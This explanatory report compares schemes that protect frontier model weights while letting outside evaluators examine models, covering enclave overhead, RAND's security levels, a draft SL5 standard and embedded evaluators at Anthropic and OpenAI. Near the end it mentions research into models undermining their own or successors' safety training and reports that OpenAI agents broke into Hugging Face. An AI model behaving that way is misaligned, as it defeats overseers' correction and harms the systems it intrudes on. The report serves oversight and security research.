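The UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens* works only with the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. It does not support many other techniques that researchers use to study models. Outside an enclave, it evaluated a model with a trillion weights in under five minutes.

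### Where the overhead comes from

Both reports on OpenMined's trials put the slowdown from GPU enclaves at under 5%, but neither measured it. The Gemini report takes the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs.

Independent measurements suggest that the figure is reasonable for some tasks. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an H100 enclave added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-weight model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported that GLM-5.1 ran 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower with vLLM-Lens. Their summary gives a range of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1, but the 38% figure seems to come from a separate run, whose times are shown below.

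| How the model ran | Enclave mode off | Enclave mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The extra delay comes mainly from communication between the main processor and the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. Normally, the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. vLLM-Lens has to run its own code between operations to copy the activations, so it turns this shortcut off. The processor then sends the operations one by one, and in an enclave that traffic has to be encrypted. The GPU's arithmetic still runs at nearly full speed. This probably also explains Hazy Research's low figure, because a long input gives the GPU a lot of work for each message it receives.

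The percentages understate how much looking inside a model slows it down. In the table, vLLM-Lens made the model 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, and with the enclave the model took almost five times as long as in normal use. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the software could keep the shortcut for every layer except those the evaluator is studying, but nobody has built this yet.

In *Attestable Audits*, most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, which raised the price per token by a factor of 21.7. The enclave itself reduced the speed by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second, but Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice as large to use it, which raised the price by another factor of 2.2. Together, these made the audit about 48 times as expensive as an ordinary run on a GPU, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They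 expected that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the newer measurements suggest that it could be much lower.

All of these are small compared with the slowdowns of encrypted computation. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, and the 27 minutes people spent on five questions in 2024 support that view.

### Do developers still have an excuse?

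Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, argued that the owners of AI models "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing access. They wrote this in February 2025, long before the Gemini pilot, and relied on two OpenMined projects. One was the GPT-2 trial. In the other, the video platform Dailymotion let researchers run approved code on private data about its recommendations. Without seeing the data, the researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. That project did not involve an enclave or access to a model's weights.

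This was thin evidence for Beers and Toner's broad claim that the basic research problems had been solved and only engineering remained. Later that year, TEE.fail broke both technologies combined in the GPT-2 trial, AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) was more cautious and described it as unclear whether enclaves on existing AI chips could be made secure enough or whether new chips would be needed.

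The claim now holds up well for evaluations in which the developer hosts the model and the evaluator receives only answers. A private benchmark run this way endangers the weights no more than a customer who sends the same number of queries. Google has shown that a large company can arrange this, so protecting the weights is a weak reason to refuse such evaluations.

Developers have better reasons to refuse requests for activations and gradients, because nobody has shown how much of this data an evaluator could export without learning the weights. They also have good reasons not to run a valuable model on hardware that an untrusted evaluator controls.

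In practice, a developer can refuse a question without giving a reason. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to then, OpenMined's process had let the owner approve or reject each question. The Gemini pilot also ran code only when both parties approved it. Beers and Toner want legislation to override some refusals, and cite a proposed US law that would make social media companies give information to vetted researchers. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists. *Beyond Training* estimates that if a regulator required enclaves for ordinary use of AI models, companies could comply within two to three years by adapting technology they already have.

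## Which schemes suit frontier weights

A scheme good enough for a small model on a phone may be useless for a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal. RAND therefore organised its 2024 study of weight theft around attackers. After interviewing about 30 experts, it defined five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for the weights |
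|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and, where possible, encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, with keys in a key-management system |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, even for authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Enclaves, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
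| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### What the levels let an evaluator do

At SL3, RAND offers three ways to work with the weights without being able to copy them:

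- a narrow interface, which gives the public tokens or logits, and lets trusted researchers also enter vectors, read the final layer's results and obtain gradients for the inputs;
- a server that runs any code but caps its total output, for example at 1% of the size of the weights per year;
- a room with no network connection, where people can use the weights freely but no electronic device may enter or leave.

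RAND warns that popular interpretability software fits none of these, because it gives its user the full weights.

The narrow interface looks less safe than it did in 2024, because researchers have recovered a small transformer block by feeding it vectors and reading its outputs. They haven't broken this kind of interface on a full model, but a security team now has more to check before approving one.

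For a one-terabyte model, a 1% cap allows 10 GB a year. The raw activations in the earlier lie-detection example came to about 12 GB, more than the whole year's allowance, while the averaged and compressed version came to about 1.5 MB. RAND recommends an even tighter cap, because a thief could store each weight in 4 bits and might need only part of the model. It suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they look, which would cut the allowance to 1 GB or less.

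RAND's other example figures are much looser. It suggests that each approved researcher could export 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. Together, those accounts could export 600 GB a year, more than twice the 250 GB that a 500-billion-weight model takes up at 4 bits per weight. That cap would hardly slow an attacker who had taken over most of the accounts.

SL4 is where RAND calls for enclaves, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that they were the right next step. An SL4 enclave has to

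- resist physical attacks;
- generate the key that encrypts the weights, and never let it out;
- run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response.

TEE.fail showed that current server enclaves do not pass the first test. The last requirement is a problem for evaluators because, read literally, it forbids exporting activations or gradients. An outsider would get only black-box access and perhaps some limited fine-tuning. RAND adds that third parties should never have access to the weights or to the protected machines that hold them.

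For SL5, RAND lets developers keep the weights either on an isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB may leave each month, or in a version of a hardware security module. Organisations use these tamper-resistant boxes to store their most sensitive keys. The version for AI models would allow only inference and restricted fine-tuning, with the limits enforced by hardware. RAND knew of no such device, and wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It expected some interpretability research to take place on the isolated network.

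### Later versions of SL5

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a non-profit taskforce that includes security engineers from AI companies. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

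Their central idea is the "Weight Enclave", a walled-off part of an isolated network, inside one building, that contains all the machines that handle the weights. Despite its name, it is much bigger than an enclave in a processor. Fine-tuning and interpretability research happen there too, using only code that has passed tests and carries an approved signature. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails.

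Thiergart and colleagues plan mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Its most valuable model may be one that no customer uses, whereas RAND had assumed that companies needed their models online to serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues also propose protecting research code and the model's outputs, because a competitor could train on those outputs.

Thiergart and colleagues find current AI chips inadequate. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. No current chip stops what the researchers call composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations to get data out. The instruments proposed for outside evaluators have a similar weakness, since a developer might approve steering and activation recording separately without considering what they reveal together. Thiergart and colleagues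 see promise in a 2024 research design that attests the whole sequence of tasks a chip performs. Another option is to allow only fixed bundles of operations that someone has checked individually and in combination.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND study's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. In July 2026, RAND extended the scale from weights to know-how, which matters for evaluators who work inside a company.

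### The schemes compared

The table below rates how well each scheme protects the weights. "Proved" means a published proof covers this adversary, under stated assumptions. "Trusted" means safety depends on people acting, or hardware working, as promised. "Untested" means there is no complete proof and no published attack that fits the case. "Broken" means researchers have recovered weights, built a working copy or defeated the protection.

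Unlike a malicious evaluator, a curious one follows the rules. The untrusted host runs the agreed software but records everything it can, and the attacker with physical access may also tamper with the machine. The ratings for scrambled, masked and split weights assume that the evaluator runs the model on its own machine. All the ratings leave out what the permitted answers reveal, because no scheme in the table prevents that.

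| Scheme | Curious evaluator | Malicious evaluator | Untrusted host | Physical access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface on the developer's servers | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | None |
| Enclave | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Broken | 7% slower |
| Scrambled weights, public base model | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 1.5 times slower |
| Scrambled weights, private base model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | 1.5 times slower |
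| Permuted weights with masks from a small store, private base model | Untested | Broken | Untested | Broken | 13 times slower |
| Split weights with single-use masks (SLIP) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | A third of the work stays with the developer |
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | Untested | Untested | Trusted | Trusted | 10,000 times slower |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Trusted | Trusted | Proved | Untested | Over 10,000 times slower |
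| Multi-party computation | Proved | Broken | Trusted | Trusted | 1,000 times slower |
| Multi-party computation with checks against cheating | Proved | Proved | Trusted | Trusted | Over 1,000 times slower |
| Multi-party computation with shuffled activations | Broken | Broken | Trusted | Trusted | Tens of times faster than the full version |

The figures come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. "Over" marks a lower bound taken from a simpler version of the same scheme. The figure for scrambling is relative to a model split between an enclave and a graphics chip without scrambling. The 1,000-fold slowdown comes from a system that treated the weights as public, and hiding them would take longer.

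Three ratings need qualification. SLIP is rated untested because its proof covers its masked messages but not the part of the weights that it gives away. Researchers have broken basic multi-party computation only on image classifiers. The "trusted" rating for enclaves against an untrusted host is generous for AMD's chips, which software attacks have broken several times without physical access.

The choice depends mostly on who owns the machines. If the developer hosts the model, as in the Gemini pilot, an ordinary interface protects the weights from the evaluator about as well as an enclave does. If someone else hosts it, every scheme in the table is either broken or untested against an attacker who can tamper with the machine. In that case, an enclave makes sense only in a data centre whose operator the developer trusts to keep such attackers out.

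### What changes at frontier scale

A frontier model is spread over many chips, and NVIDIA's H100 enclaves did not protect the direct links between them. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 graphics chips and 36 main processors. This should stop someone from reading the weights off a cable within the rack. Physical access remains an open question, because the attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted memory modules and the keys behind attestation.

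Large developers also use chips from several makers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's did not yet support enclaves. The newsletter concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. A developer could keep an evaluation on the best-protected chips, but a thief would target the copies of the weights held elsewhere.

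The draft SL5 standard makes it difficult to spread a model across several sites, because each Weight Enclave has to stay in one building and any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training across several sites impossible. They don't know whether even several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance link against a state.

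The slower schemes take even longer on larger models. If running time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the fastest single-chip homomorphic encryption would need over 90 minutes to process a 128-token prompt with a 500-billion-weight model.

The value of the target matters at least as much as its size. Most published attacks came from small academic teams with cheap equipment, whereas the SL5 attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion. An untested scheme is therefore a much greater risk for a frontier model than for a shop's product recommender. A state could assign hundreds of people to attack a scheme that has had only one serious critic so far, and it wouldn't publish the result.

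Frontier developers might have an advantage because they usually keep their base models private, and the four main attacks on scrambled weights relied on a public base model. The attack on masks from a small store did not rely on one. It is unknown whether scrambling would protect a frontier model whose base has never been public, so the table lists that case separately as untested.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

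RAND's levels are based on the attacker. In May 2026 RUSI's taskforce instead rated what could go wrong with each kind of access an evaluator might have. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, based the ratings on three workshops and consultations, which involved 39 experts in all. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The rating doesn't measure how likely the harm is. The table shows five of the eight risks in the taskforce's matrix, with a dash where the taskforce gave no rating.

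| What the evaluator can access | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | High | – |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
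| Training data | – | High | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, because it allows direct tampering. They also point to ordinary failures such as stolen passwords and accounts that nobody closes. Passwords that expire automatically would help with these failures, whichever scheme protects the weights.

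The matrix is a useful checklist for a contract, but it doesn't help a developer choose between technical schemes. It puts activations and weights in the same row and doesn't factor in how much data leaves, so an evaluator who receives 256 averaged numbers per reply gets the same "high" rating for theft as one who can read every weight. To guard against theft, the taskforce recommends enclaves and environments that allow no exports, along with session logs, staff screening and rules on destroying data. It calls the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical.

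### "Appropriate" access in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to have them tested for dangerous abilities. A Code of Practice from July 2025 spells out that duty, and calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the code says that appropriate may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but not what an evaluator should be able to do in each case. They propose an answer:

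| Standard in the code | Proposed access | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in abilities |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

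This is their reading of the code, and regulators may not share it. It also conflicts with RAND's advice. A model with a step change in abilities most needs white-box testing, but it is also the most likely to need SL4 or SL5, where outsiders may not access the weights and an enclave outputs only answers.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that privacy-preserving tools could let evaluators run white-box analyses through an interface without holding the weights. For this to work at SL4, a developer would have to relax RAND's rule and let the enclave output some approved measurements. Otherwise, evaluators have to go to where the weights are.

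### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 two developers began giving independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

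OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, the research organisation Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. The access is narrower. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety training (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

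OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the four assessors good choices.

Embedded evaluators can examine things that no scheme in the comparison table covers, not even an enclave with a perfect set of instruments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings.

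The arrangement protects the weights from evaluators the way a company protects them from its own staff. No copy has to leave the building, and the company can watch what the evaluators do. But each evaluator is one more person a spy could bribe or impersonate, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to a few dozen people. A developer at SL4 would also have to decide whether an embedded evaluator counts as a third party.

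Know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways in which a company's methods could leak, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Encryption can't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn, so OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Evaluators who work on a company's equipment also can't easily hide their tests from the company, so their own secrets are less safe than in the Gemini pilot.

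The access came with limits on publication, which became visible within three weeks. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

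METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from cases it marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The reports cover different subjects, one of which, how much AI speeds up a company's research, is unusually sensitive. Still, the comparison suggests that evaluators who see more may be able to publish a smaller share of what they see. Apollo negotiated a similar safeguard with OpenAI, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

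Independence is a separate concern. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive had compared them.

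METR has at least disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
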